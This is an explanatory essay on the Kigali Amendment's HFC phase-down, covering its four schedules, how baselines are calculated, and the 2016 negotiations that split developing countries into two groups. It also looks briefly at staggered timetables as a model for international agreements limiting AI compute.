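# The Kigali Amendment's two developing-country groups and staggered schedules as a model for AI agreements

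## The ozone treaty, HFCs and the AI question

The Kigali Amendment commits countries to cut their production and use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that cool refrigerators and air conditioners but strongly warm the climate once they escape. Delegates adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016 as an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties (the states that have joined, plus the European Union) had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

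Countries cut HFCs on different schedules. Most developed countries began in 2019, most developing countries reached their first limit in 2024, and ten others (India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states) will reach theirs in 2028. The Protocol had long given developing countries more time than developed ones, but the Kigali Amendment was the first to give some developing countries more time than others. This feature might serve as a model for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), whose members would also start from very unequal positions.

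### Developing countries in the 1987 treaty

The Protocol grew out of the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which states promised to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not commit to reducing anything. Binding limits came two years later and were mild by later standards. The explainer *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?* from NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, describes the first package as a 50 per cent cut by 1998 in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and a freeze on halons, which put out fires. Parties have tightened and extended the limits many times since. In November 2026 the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services the treaty, said the world had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

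Article 5 of the treaty gave developing countries their own terms from the start. Under the original wording, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a country qualified if it was a developing country and its yearly consumption of CFCs and halons was below 0.3 kilograms per head, either on the day the treaty took effect for it or at some point in the Protocol's first ten years. The kilograms are weighted by how much ozone each substance destroys. "Developing country" sounds vague, so the parties agreed on a list at their first meeting, which Ecolex's *Decision I/12E* (1989) records. A country can ask to come off the list, as Cyprus, Romania and Croatia later did.

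Countries that pass both tests are Article 5 parties, and the rest are non-Article 5 parties. These are the treaty's nearest equivalents of "developing" and "developed" countries, but the numerical test is based on how much CFC and halon a country used before 1999, not on its current income. Bahrain was on the 1989 list and is still an Article 5 party.

An Article 5 party got a grace period. It could delay each limit by ten years and meanwhile increase its use of CFCs and halons, provided it stayed under 0.3 kilograms per head. A country of 50 million people could thus go up to 15,000 weighted tonnes a year. When the delay ran out, the limits applied to its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or to 0.3 kilograms per head, whichever was lower. So a country that used more in the mid-1990s got a higher starting point, up to that ceiling. Developed countries had to freeze their CFC use from July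 1989, and developing countries from July 1999. edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* reported that developing countries got the extra decade because they needed time to find money and bring in alternative technologies. From 1990 a Multilateral Fund, which developed countries pay into, also met developing countries' agreed extra costs.

The gap for CFCs grew from ten years to fourteen. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end all CFC use by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones. In Copenhagen two years later, they brought the developed countries' date forward to 1996. The developing countries' delay still ran from the London dates, as the current wording of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* specifies, so their deadline remained 2010.

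For the next family of gases, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the parties replaced the fixed delay with a separate schedule for developing countries. It has a freeze in 2013, cuts in 2015, 2020 and 2025, and a phase-out by 2030, except for a small allowance, mostly for servicing old equipment. Developed countries had to stop nearly all production by 2020. All Article 5 parties, whatever their size, have the same HCFC dates.

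### Why HFCs came under an ozone treaty

HFCs are in wide use largely because the treaty worked. As CFCs were phased out, manufacturers first switched to HCFCs, which by NOAA's figures do 88 to 98 per cent less damage to the ozone layer than the same amount of CFC-11, the most common benchmark. The parties always intended HCFCs to be temporary. As HCFCs were phased out too, manufacturers moved to HFCs, which contain no chlorine or bromine and so do not directly threaten the ozone layer.

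HFCs do trap heat. According to NOAA's *How has the protection of climate by the Montreal Protocol expanded beyond*, a kilogram of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, has 1,470 times the warming effect of a kilogram of carbon dioxide over a century. For HFO-1234yf, a newer substitute, the figure is below 1.

HFC emissions were still small when countries decided to limit them, and even now they make up only about 2 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The case for limits was that HFC use was growing quickly. Consumption in 2016 was rising by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs and more people were buying air conditioners and refrigerators. At those rates, consumption doubles every five to seven years. The Secretariat cites a projection that, without the amendment,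 emissions would have grown from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. NOAA uses a projection at the upper end of the range, with about 5 billion tonnes in 2050 and nearly double that by 2100. It estimates that the amendment, if countries comply, will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming this century. Emissions would almost certainly have risen without the amendment, but the size of the rise can't be observed, and estimates of it depend on how much air conditioning one assumes people would have bought.

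It was less obvious that an ozone treaty should cover HFCs, which do not deplete ozone and which countries already reported under the UN climate convention. The Secretariat's legal argument is that the Vienna Convention obliges its parties to protect people and the environment from harmful effects, including changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. The practical argument seems stronger. Substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs, though not all, and in that situation it is easier to limit production and trade than to count leaks from millions of machines. The Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius made the first formal proposal in 2009, and agreement took another seven years.

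### What the limits count

A country's HFC limit applies to its consumption, which Article 1 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes of a gas, imports 30 and exports 50 has consumed 80 tonnes, whether the gas leaked out that year or went into a warehouse. Countries that make HFCs also have a separate limit on production.

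Production excludes gas that the country destroys by an approved method, gas used entirely to make other chemicals, and recycled gas. A country's consumption also excludes gas that arrives inside finished products. If a factory in one country fills an air conditioner that a shop in another country sells, the gas counts toward the first country's consumption. Refrigerant that the second country imports in cylinders to top up the machine later counts toward the second country's consumption.

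Since one HFC can warm the climate many times more than another, the parties add them up in CO2-equivalent, which is tonnes of gas multiplied by the gas's global warming potential (its warming effect relative to the same mass of carbon dioxide). If the 80 tonnes above were all HFC-134a, they would come to about 118,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent at NOAA's value. For compliance, countries must use the values in the treaty's annexes, so a scientific revision does not change any country's limit until the parties agree to it. A country can therefore meet its limit by using less gas or by switching to gases that count for less, such as from HFC-134a to HFC-32, which counts about half as much per tonne.

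Each limit is a percentage of a baseline, which each country calculates from its own past consumption. A developing country's first limit is a freeze at 100 per cent of the baseline. A phase-down then lowers the limit in steps to a level that the country may keep, which for HFCs is 15 or 20 per cent of the baseline. CFCs and HCFCs instead had a phase-out, which ends at zero except for a few uses that the parties exempt.

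### Amendments and adjustments

The parties can change the treaty in two ways, which differ in whom they bind. Adding a new family of substances requires an amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 9*, from the Vienna Convention, sets out the procedure. The parties first seek consensus, and if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the text. The amendment then binds only the states that ratify it.

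An amendment normally takes effect once two-thirds of the parties have ratified it, unless its drafters choose another number, and at Kigali they chose twenty. The notice in the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017) confirms that ratifications reached that number on 17 November 2017, and the HFC limits took effect on 1 January 2019. A country that ratifies later becomes bound by them ninety days after it submits its ratification. The 22 parties that still had not ratified in November 2026, including Algeria and Libya, had no HFC limits to meet.

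An adjustment changes the amounts or dates for substances the treaty already covers, and it needs no ratification. Once decided, it binds all parties, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice goes out. Few treaties require states to accept so much in advance, but the voting rule gives them some protection. If consensus fails, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the non-Article 5 parties voting, so neither group can impose a faster schedule on the other. The parties have never held a vote of any kind. In July 2026, a dispute over committee seats threatened to force the first vote in the Protocol's history, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) noted, but the parties settled it by acclamation.

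The treaty has achieved a good deal through adjustments. One in 2007 brought the end of HCFCs forward by about a decade. The HFC schedules agreed in 2016 can be adjusted too. The parties could tighten them for every country that has accepted the amendment, without seeking new approval from national parliaments.

### What was new in 2016

Before Kigali, the ozone treaty usually set one schedule for developed countries and another for developing countries. In some cases all parties shared the same schedule. For example, they all had to end the use of hydrobromofluorocarbons, a minor group of chemicals, by 1996. The treaty also made some allowances for particular countries from the beginning. The 1987 text let a developed country with CFC factories already under construction add their future output to its production baseline, if it finished them by the end of 1990 and kept its consumption under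 0.5 kilograms per head. This gave certain countries a more generous baseline but not later dates.

The Kigali Amendment has two schedules for developed countries and two for developing countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft of its anniversary note, lists this among the amendment's innovations. Five developed (non-Article 5) parties in eastern Europe and central Asia have slightly different baselines and steps from the rest. Most developing (Article 5) parties form Group 1, and the ten countries in the Middle East and South Asia with a later freeze form Group 2. The Secretariat says Group 2 exists because some alternatives to HFCs work less well in very hot places and negotiators expected better ones to take time to develop. Countries at Kigali also disagreed about money and room for growth, so heat is probably not the only reason.

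### The AI question

An agreement to limit AI would need its own measurable quantities, and the usual candidate is compute, meaning the processing capacity or the number of operations that developers use to train and run AI models. In a training run, computers produce a model by processing very large amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. The size of the run is the total number of operations. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory whose models are among the most capable in existence. States might agree to cap the size of a single training run or the compute within their borders, or to place duties only on frontier developers.

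Few states host a frontier developer, and most have little compute. If all states froze on the same day, each would stay at the level it had reached. A government about to build its first large data centres would be in much the same position as a developing country with few refrigerators in 1987, and it might well refuse to sign. Negotiators might therefore want a later timetable for such states, to give them room to grow and time to set up a regulator. The states furthest ahead would go first, as developed countries did with CFCs. Negotiators might perhaps want more than two timetables, because a state developing a large AI industry has more to lose from an early freeze than one with no such plans.

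## The four schedules and how a baseline is calculated

The ten Group 2 countries got later dates for their HFC limits and later baseline years, the years whose consumption is used to calculate the baseline. A country whose HFC use is growing quickly benefits more from the later baseline years than from the later dates.

### Dates and percentages

The table below follows the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F*, a one-page summary of the HFC rules. Each percentage is the share of the baseline that a country may still consume, so a limit of 15 per cent means a cut of 85 per cent. Countries that make HFCs apply the same percentages to a separate production baseline.

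| | Most non-Article 5 parties | Five non-Article 5 parties | Article 5, Group 1 | Article 5, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze at 100% | none | none | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 90% from 2019 | 95% from 2020 | 90% from 2029 | 90% from 2032 |
| Second cut | 60% from 2024 | 65% from 2025 | 70% from 2035 | 80% from 2037 |
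| Third cut | 30% from 2029 | 30% from 2029 | 50% from 2040 | 70% from 2042 |
| Fourth cut | 20% from 2034 | 20% from 2034 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |
| Fifth cut | 15% from 2036 | 15% from 2036 | none | none |

The five non-Article 5 parties in the second column are Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, which the parties adopted with the amendment, lists these five and the ten members of Group 2. The schedules still stand as agreed in 2016, and the Ozone Secretariat's summary of the parties' November 2026 meeting reports no change to them.

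Developed countries started with a cut rather than a freeze. Group 1 countries have a five-year freeze at 100 per cent of their baseline before their first cut, and Group 2 countries have a four-year freeze.

Group 2's freeze comes four years after Group 1's, its first cut three years after, and its remaining cuts two years after, so the usual description of Group 2 as four years behind fits only the freeze. Group 2's middle cuts are also smaller, and it doesn't have to get down to 70 per cent of its baseline until 2042, seven years after Group 1. The difference between the two groups' limits is widest in 2045 and 2046, when Group 1 will be at 20 per cent and Group 2 still at 70. Group 2 then has to drop from 70 to 15 per cent in a single step, the largest in the table.

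Some duties under the amendment have no separate dates for Group 2. One concerns HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, each tonne of which counts as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2J* requires every party that makes HCFCs or HFCs to destroy its HFC-23 emissions as far as practicable from 2020. Developing countries may delay only the percentages in the table, so the 2020 date applies to them too. Parties also had to license HFC imports and exports from 2019, though developing countries in either group could wait until 2021 if they were not ready.

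### The formula

All four schedules use the same formula:

baseline = average yearly HFC consumption over the three baseline years + a fixed share of the HCFC baseline

The share is 65 per cent for all developing countries, 15 per cent for most developed countries and 25 per cent for the five ex-Soviet states.

Countries already had an HCFC baseline from the earlier rules on HCFCs. For a developing country, it is average HCFC consumption in 2009 and 2010. For a developed country, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2F*, it is 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8 per cent of 1989 CFC consumption. The HCFC rules weight each gas by the damage it does to the ozone layer, so countries have to recalculate the baseline in CO2-equivalent before they can add it to their HFC consumption.

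They do so using the warming values in the amendment's text, published by the Ozone Secretariat as *The Kigali Amendment (2016)*. The text gives HCFC-22 a value of 1,810 and HFC-134a a value of 1,430, slightly below NOAA's 1,470. Suppose a developing country consumed an average of 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year in 2009 and 2010, and no other HCFC. Its HCFC baseline is 1.81 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. 65 per cent of that, about 1.18 million tonnes, is added to its HFC baseline, which is equivalent to adding about 823 tonnes of HFC-134a a year.

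The HCFC part of the formula was already settled when delegates met in Kigali in October 2016. The HFC part was also settled for developed countries, because their last baseline year was 2013. Developing countries agreed to limits based on future years. Group 1's baseline years began a little over three years after the meeting, and Group 2's began a little over seven years after it. The Ozone Secretariat expects to establish Group 2's baselines from 2027, once those countries have reported data for all three years. Until then, India and the other nine countries in Group 2 know their percentages up to 2047 but not the quantities those percentages represent.

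### Why HCFCs count towards an HFC baseline

A country gets HFC allowances for its past use of HCFCs because some HCFC users would have to switch to HFCs. Countries were still phasing out HCFCs under the earlier rules, according to *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, by OzonAction, the UN Environment Programme's branch for helping developing countries comply. A baseline that counted only HFCs would leave no room for the users who had to switch.

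This also helps to explain why developing countries got a larger share. From 2011 to 2013, developed countries could consume no more than 25 per cent of their HCFC baseline, so most of their HCFC users had already switched to something else, and any switch to HFCs already counted in their HFC consumption. From 2020 to 2022, developing countries could still consume up to 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline, which is also the share they may add. Negotiators may have based the share on that limit.

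The figure fits Group 2 less well. The HCFC limit for developing countries fell to 32.5 per cent in 2025. In two of Group 2's three baseline years, a country that complied therefore had at most half as much HCFC left to replace as the formula includes. If the country's HCFC users have already switched to HFCs, the formula counts their consumption twice, once in average HFC consumption and again in the HCFC share.

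Some Group 1 countries get the same windfall. The International Climate Initiative's *The 'HCFC adder' in the Kigali Amendment baseline calculation* (2021) reports that many developing countries cut HCFCs much faster than the treaty required, with help from the Multilateral Fund, and calls the resulting baselines severely overestimated. For example, a country with an HCFC baseline of 40 units might use only 10 units by 2020. The formula would still add 26 units, which is 16 more than the country could need to replace its remaining HCFCs one for one. CEEW, an Indian research institute, also counts inflated baselines among the threats to the amendment's aims.

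Countries need part of this share to replace HCFCs, though. A common replacement for HCFC-22 in air conditioners is a blend of equal parts HFC-32 and HFC-125. The treaty calculates a blend's global warming potential as the weighted average of its ingredients, here about 2,088, which is 15 per cent more than that of HCFC-22. A country that made this switch everywhere would need more than one unit of HFC allowance for each unit of HCFC it gave up. A flaw in the formula is that it adds the same 65 per cent whether a country has already made most of the switch or still has most of it to make.

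### A worked example

Applying both groups' rules to the same hypothetical country shows how much it gains from the later timetable. The numbers are invented, and the calculation uses the treaty's formula, not a published estimate. The country consumes 100 units of HFCs in 2020 (a unit might be a million tonnes of CO2-equivalent), and its consumption grows by 10 per cent a year until a limit applies. Its HCFC baseline is 40 units, and it may add 65 per cent of that, or 26 units, to its HFC baseline.

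In Group 1, its baseline is the average of 100, 110 and 121, plus 26:

110.3 + 26 = 136.3 units

In Group 2, consumption in the baseline years has grown to 146.4, 161.1 and 177.2, so the baseline is:

161.5 + 26 = 187.5 units

The Group 2 baseline is 1.38 times the Group 1 baseline, although the country and its growth rate are the same. Without the HCFC share, the ratio would be 1.46, which is four years of growth at 10 per cent. The HCFC share lowers the ratio because it adds the same 26 units to both baselines.

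Adding up the percentages for each year from 2028, when both groups have limits, to 2050 gives the effect of the later steps:

- Group 1 has one year at 100 per cent, six at 90, five at 70, five at 50 and six at 20, which makes 13.6 times the baseline.
- Group 2 has four years at 100 per cent, five at 90, five at 80, five at 70 and four at 15, which makes 16.6 times the baseline.

The later steps therefore increase the country's total allowed consumption by a factor of 16.6 divided by 13.6, or 1.22. Over the whole period, the country may consume about 1,854 units in Group 1 and about 3,113 in Group 2, or 1.68 times as much. This ratio is the product of 1.38 for the baseline and 1.22 for the steps. At this growth rate, the choice of baseline years therefore matters more than the later dates and smaller cuts combined.

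In the example, the two countries have almost the same allowance after the last step, although Group 2 must cut by 85 per cent and Group 1 by only 80. The Group 2 country has the larger baseline, so its remaining 15 per cent comes to 28 units a year, compared with 27 for the Group 1 country's remaining 20 per cent.

These totals leave out 2024 to 2027, when Group 2 has no limit. If the country kept growing at 10 per cent, it would consume about 679 units in those four years, while Group 1's freeze would allow 545, which adds 134 units to the gap. In Group 2, the country would be using 195 units by 2027, more than its baseline, so its 2028 "freeze" would be a cut of about 4 per cent. In Group 1, it would use 133 units in 2023 and could still grow a little before it reached its limit.

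There was some dispute at the time about how much the baseline years mattered. With three days of talks left in Kigali, the Centre for Science and Environment, a New Delhi research group, accused developed countries of "quibbling" over them in its *28th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016). On this arithmetic, however, the choice of years made a substantial difference. Delegates had no official estimate to settle the matter. The Protocol's expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), had calculated the climate benefits of four proposed schedules but told the meeting it had not looked at the impact of late baselines for developing countries, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016).

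Setting baseline years in the future also gives countries a reason to consume more during them. Each extra unit consumed in one of the three baseline years raises the baseline by a third of a unit. By 2050, that adds up to about 5.5 units of extra allowance for a Group 2 country and about 5.9 for a Group 1 country, whose limits start four years earlier. Stored gas counts as consumption, so the country does not have to use the extra gas. The parties agreed that the Multilateral Fund will not pay to convert factory capacity added after the first day of a group's baseline years. A country that builds new HFC plants to raise its baseline therefore has to convert them at its own expense, but the rule does not limit stockpiling.

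### How much depends on growth

A growth rate of 10 per cent a year was a reasonable assumption in 2016. The Ozone Secretariat says world consumption was then growing by 10 to 15 per cent. The EU argued in Kigali that a five-year delay would double HFCs' yearly climate impact by 2030, which implies growth of about 15 per cent. The 10 per cent rate is less reliable for the 2020s, since the Secretariat reports that developing countries' combined consumption began to fall in 2023.

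The next table repeats the example with other growth rates. The effect of the later steps is 1.22 in every row because it depends only on the treaty's percentages.

| Growth per year | Group 1 baseline | Group 2 baseline | Baseline effect | Ratio of total allowances, 2028–2050 | Final yearly limit, Group 1 / Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 126 | 126 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 25 / 19 |
| 3% | 129 | 142 | 1.10 | 1.34 | 26 / 21 |
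| 5% | 131 | 154 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 26 / 23 |
| 10% | 136 | 188 | 1.38 | 1.68 | 27 / 28 |
| 15% | 142 | 228 | 1.61 | 1.97 | 28 / 34 |

If consumption is not growing, the later baseline years do not increase the country's allowance, and it gains only from the later steps. The two effects are equal when consumption grows by a little over 6 per cent a year. Above that rate, the later baseline years add more than the later steps, and at 15 per cent the two together nearly double the total allowance.

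Growth also determines whether Group 2's stricter final cut of 85 per cent gives a country a lower final limit than it would have had in Group 1. The limit is lower if growth is below about 9 per cent, and nearly a fifth lower if growth is 3 per cent. Above 9 per cent, the limit is higher. When the parties agreed to the 85 per cent cut, they could not know which outcome it would produce for any of the ten countries.

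The choice of years matters less for a country with a long history of HCFC use and little HFC use, because the fixed HCFC component makes up more of its baseline. If the country in the example had an HCFC baseline of 100 units instead of 40, the baseline effect at 10 per cent growth would be 1.29 rather than 1.38.

### The ex-Soviet terms

Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan also got easier terms than their peers, but of a different kind. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, Russia and Belarus proposed in July 2016 a baseline from 2009 to 2013 and a first limit of 100 per cent of that baseline in 2020. The EU and a group of other developed countries, including the United States and Japan, wanted a baseline from 2011 to 2013 and a first limit of 90 per cent in 2019.

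The final terms use the majority's baseline years and Russia and Belarus's start date. The first limit, 95 per cent of the baseline, is halfway between the two proposals. The five countries' second cut, to 65 per cent, comes a year after the other developed countries cut to 60 per cent. From 2029 the five follow the same percentages as all other developed countries, but they keep the larger HCFC share in their baselines.

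These concessions are small compared with Group 2's. If a developed country's HFC consumption averaged 100 units a year from 2011 to 2013 and its HCFC baseline is again 40, its HFC baseline is 106 units on the main terms and 110 on the ex-Soviet ones. From 2020 to 2050 it may consume about 1,140 units on the main terms and 1,265 on the ex-Soviet ones, or 11 per cent more. In this case most of the benefit comes from the easier early steps, and after 2029 the annual limit is only about 4 per cent higher. The ex-Soviet states also had no limit in 2019, the first year of the main schedule.

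Group 2 follows its own timetable until its last step in 2047, when its percentage still differs from Group 1's. Its baselines also use different years from Group 1's, so the two groups' limits would differ even if the parties later gave them the same percentages. To remove the advantage a fast-growing Group 2 country gets from its baseline, the parties would have to change the baseline or set that country a lower percentage than Group 1's.

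## How developing countries were split into two groups in 2016

Negotiators split developing countries into two groups late in the talks. Countries had been discussing limits on HFCs since 2009, and in July 2016 there were still six competing sets of dates for developing countries. On 11 October developing countries proposed two sets of baseline years, and delegates adopted the amendment four days later. The ten countries in Group 2 got the baseline years and freeze date that the Gulf states had asked for in July.

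### From the first proposal to the Dubai pathway

Micronesia and Mauritius made the first proposal in 2009. In 2010 Micronesia submitted one proposal and the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted another. Mexico is an Article 5 party, so the North American proposal had a developing country among its sponsors. Neither made much progress. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the parties spent several years arguing over whether to set up a negotiating group on HFCs at all. In July 2016 Russia still maintained that HFCs fell outside the Protocol's mandate, though by then it had agreed to let the talks go ahead.

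India made its own proposal in April 2015. The Shakti Foundation, an Indian energy policy organisation, calls this the first time India showed it would accept an HFC phase-down under the Protocol. India proposed a 2028–2030 baseline and a 2031 freeze for developing countries, and it kept to those dates until autumn 2016. The EU also made a proposal, so the parties had four to consider.

In Dubai in November 2015, the parties agreed to work towards an amendment within a year. Their plan, called the Dubai pathway, provided for extra meetings in 2016. The parties would first look for solutions to a list of difficulties, such as funding and hot climates, and then negotiate the amendment itself. In April 2016 they agreed in principle on an exemption for very hot countries. They did not agree on most of the kinds of cost that the Multilateral Fund could cover until the early hours of 17 July, in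 Vienna. The next day they began to discuss the proposals, and countries bargained openly over dates for the first time.

### Six sets of dates in Vienna

Developing countries disagreed with each other in Vienna at least as much as with developed countries. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *3rd Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP 3)* (2016) reports their positions. Rwanda, speaking for the African Group, proposed a baseline from 2017 to 2019. Saudi Arabia suggested waiting until ten years after the amendment's adoption. Kuwait wanted to put off choosing the years until developed countries had made 70 to 80 per cent of their cuts.

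Some of the disagreement was about data. Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia said that reliable figures on HFC use were hard to get, and some developing countries had no system for collecting them. This made it difficult to accept a baseline from years that had already begun. Armenia and Australia replied that most countries had also lacked accounts of their CFC use when the treaty set the CFC baselines, and the CFC phase-out had succeeded anyway.

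A larger problem was that many developing countries still used few HFCs. The EU acknowledged that an early baseline for these countries would consist mostly of the HCFC share, with little or no HFC use. China, India and Pakistan said that a phase-down should not hold back their economic growth. Saudi Arabia argued that a later baseline would help avoid double conversions, in which a factory switches from HCFCs to HFCs and then has to switch again a few years later.

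Iran proposed baselines for developing countries that varied with national circumstances, and Saudi Arabia proposed sets of baselines for types of situation rather than for individual countries. By the last day, Patrick McInerney of Australia, who co-chaired the negotiating group, was reporting two possible designs. In one, countries could choose between two fixed periods. In the other, each could pick its own three years from a longer range. The first design is close to what developing countries proposed in October.

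The EU and seven other developed countries tried to rescue the meeting by jointly proposing that all countries add 25 per cent of their HCFC baseline. Several developing countries thought this would make their baselines smaller, and a few were angry. The African Group and some Latin American countries then offered a compromise. Some developing countries supported these two proposals, but a few refused to work with either. The meeting ended with a chart of six positions, reproduced in the UN Environment Programme's *Party proposals regarding baselines, freeze dates and first reduction steps*. The table below compares these positions with the outcome.

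| | Baseline wanted in July | Freeze wanted in July | Baseline agreed | Freeze agreed | Change in freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2028–2030 | 2031 | 2024–2026 | 2028 | 3 years earlier |
| Iran | 2024–2027 | 2029 | 2024–2026 | 2028 | 1 year earlier |
| Six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 2028 | 2024–2026 | 2028 | none |
| Pakistan | 2019–2025 | 2025–2026 | 2024–2026 | 2028 | 2–3 years later |
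| China | 2019–2025 | 2025–2026 | 2020–2022 | 2024 | 1–2 years earlier |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Argentina, Cuba, English-speaking Caribbean | 2021–2023 | 2025 | 2020–2022 | 2024 | 1 year earlier |
| African Group, Pacific islands, 14 Latin American countries | 2017–2019 | 2021 | 2020–2022 | 2024 | 3 years later |

The EU and the other developed countries also supported the dates in the last row. Argentina's position was still subject to its government's approval.

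Group 2's dates exactly match the Gulf states' July position, although India is the group's best-known member. India accepted a freeze three years earlier and a baseline four years earlier than it had sought. In July, Pakistan had asked for the same dates as China, but it received a later freeze than it had requested. Iraq does not appear in the July chart.

Latin America and the island states were each divided. Fourteen Latin American countries, including Mexico, Chile and Colombia, wanted a freeze in 2021, while Brazil and Argentina wanted 2025. The Pacific islands also wanted 2021, but the English-speaking Caribbean islands preferred 2025.

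The earliest dates had the most supporters. One delegate counted 121 parties behind the 2017–2019 baseline, including the EU, its 28 member states at the time and seven other developed countries. The remaining 85 or so were a clear majority of the 147 developing countries, but they still had to accept a freeze three years later than they wanted. The parties work by consensus, so a majority could not impose its dates on China or India, and an amendment without those two would have achieved much less. A few delegates were not very reassured by the count of 121, because some of the large producers were holding out for later dates.

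### What the proposals would have achieved

In Vienna the parties had asked TEAP, the Protocol's expert panel, to estimate what the four formal proposals would achieve and what they would cost the Multilateral Fund. TEAP presented its results in Kigali on 10 October. The next table gives its figures for the developing-country schedules up to 2050, and the last column divides the cost by the emissions avoided.

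| Proposal | Emissions avoided (Mt CO2e) | Cost to the Fund (US$ billion) | Cost per tonne avoided (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 75,850 | 3.4–5.3 | 0.05–0.07 |
| Island states | 74,890 | 4.6–7.0 | 0.06–0.09 |
| EU | 53,260 | 5.6–8.5 | 0.10–0.16 |
| India | 26,130 | 9.3–14.2 | 0.36–0.54 |

On these figures, India's schedule would avoid about a third as many tonnes as North America's and cost the Fund nearly three times as much, making each tonne avoided about eight times as expensive. This is probably because HFC use keeps growing until the limits apply, so a later start leaves more factories to convert and more machines that need refrigerant. Even so, the highest cost in the table is about 54 cents a tonne.

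The four proposals differed far less for developed countries, where TEAP estimated they would avoid between 10,000 and 12,470 Mt of emissions. The choice of dates for developing countries therefore affected the total about twenty times as much, at least up to 2050.

The estimate for India is probably too low. India intended to agree on intermediate cuts later, but TEAP assumed there would be none before 2050, according to UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016). Canada, which had co-sponsored the North American proposal, pointed out that including intermediate cuts would raise the benefits. The EU made the same complaint about how TEAP had treated its own proposal. The ranking might well stay the same after a correction, since an earlier freeze also prevents growth in the years before any cuts, but the gap between the Indian and North American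 proposals would be smaller.

TEAP also left out several things that mattered for the final deal. It had not considered the effect of late baselines, or whether countries would produce more HFCs to raise their baselines. It had no consumption figures for individual countries, and it assumed that alternatives would be equally available everywhere, which it admitted was unrealistic. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria, had just published a much higher estimate of the costs, which TEAP had not had time to study. None of the four proposals divided developing countries into two groups. Delegates first saw that idea as a formal proposal the day after TEAP's presentation, so they had no estimate of its effect on emissions.

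### The week in Kigali

On Tuesday 11 October, Kuwait, speaking for the developing countries, proposed two sets of baseline years, 2020–2022 and 2024–2026. It gave no freeze dates and did not say which countries would use which years. Brazil explained that developing countries were still negotiating the other details among themselves.

China's delegate defended the proposal, saying that developing countries had very diverse positions and that two baselines would let each country choose the one that suited its circumstances. The EU was willing to consider the idea but wanted more information. Canada objected that it was difficult to negotiate without knowing which countries would choose which years, and said this information would also help show the climate benefit.

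Canada's argument had merit, because a country whose HFC use is growing by 10 per cent a year may consume about two-thirds more under Group 2's final terms than under Group 1's. China's choice of group would therefore have affected total emissions more than the choices of dozens of small countries.

It was still unclear that week which countries would join which group. Down To Earth, a New Delhi magazine that the Centre for Science and Environment helps to publish, reported in *Countries close to agreeing on a dual baseline for HFC phase down* that China would lead the earlier group and the other large HFC users would join the later one. Another of its articles cited unnamed sources who said India favoured this arrangement. In the end, Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia and Thailand joined China in the earlier group.

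Russia and Belarus had already asked for their own baseline in July, although the magazine also reported that they asked after developing countries had proposed two.

The end dates seem to have emerged by Thursday. That morning, the EU's climate commissioner, Miguel Arias Cañete, publicly mentioned proposed schedules running to 2045 or 2047, the years in which the two groups are now due to make their last cuts. But the negotiating group adjourned that night without discussing several critical issues, and many delegates lost hope of a deal.

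More than 40 ministers were in Kigali, so negotiators could no longer stall by saying they had to consult their capitals. Countries held several high-level bilateral meetings on Friday morning, and a small informal group put together the final package that evening. Because these meetings were private, it is easier to see which dates each country accepted than why it accepted them.

Baselines, freeze dates and later cuts formed a single package, so a country that objected to one date had to accept it or reject the whole package. When the negotiating group discussed the package on Friday, Indonesia said its government had consulted industry and had a mandate to accept a freeze in 2025, not 2024. Thailand doubted that its industry would be ready by 2024, and Cambodia also preferred 2025. Indonesia said it would not block consensus, and all three countries settled for having their views recorded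 in the meeting's report. The EU thanked Indonesia and Thailand for their flexibility and noted that the 65 per cent HCFC share would help countries comply.

The like-minded Latin American countries, the African Group and the island states wanted earlier dates, but they also compromised. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they accepted 2024 so that there would be only two groups of developing countries. Each further group would have given countries another set of terms to compare with their own, and the treaty's drafters already found two groups awkward to put into legal text.

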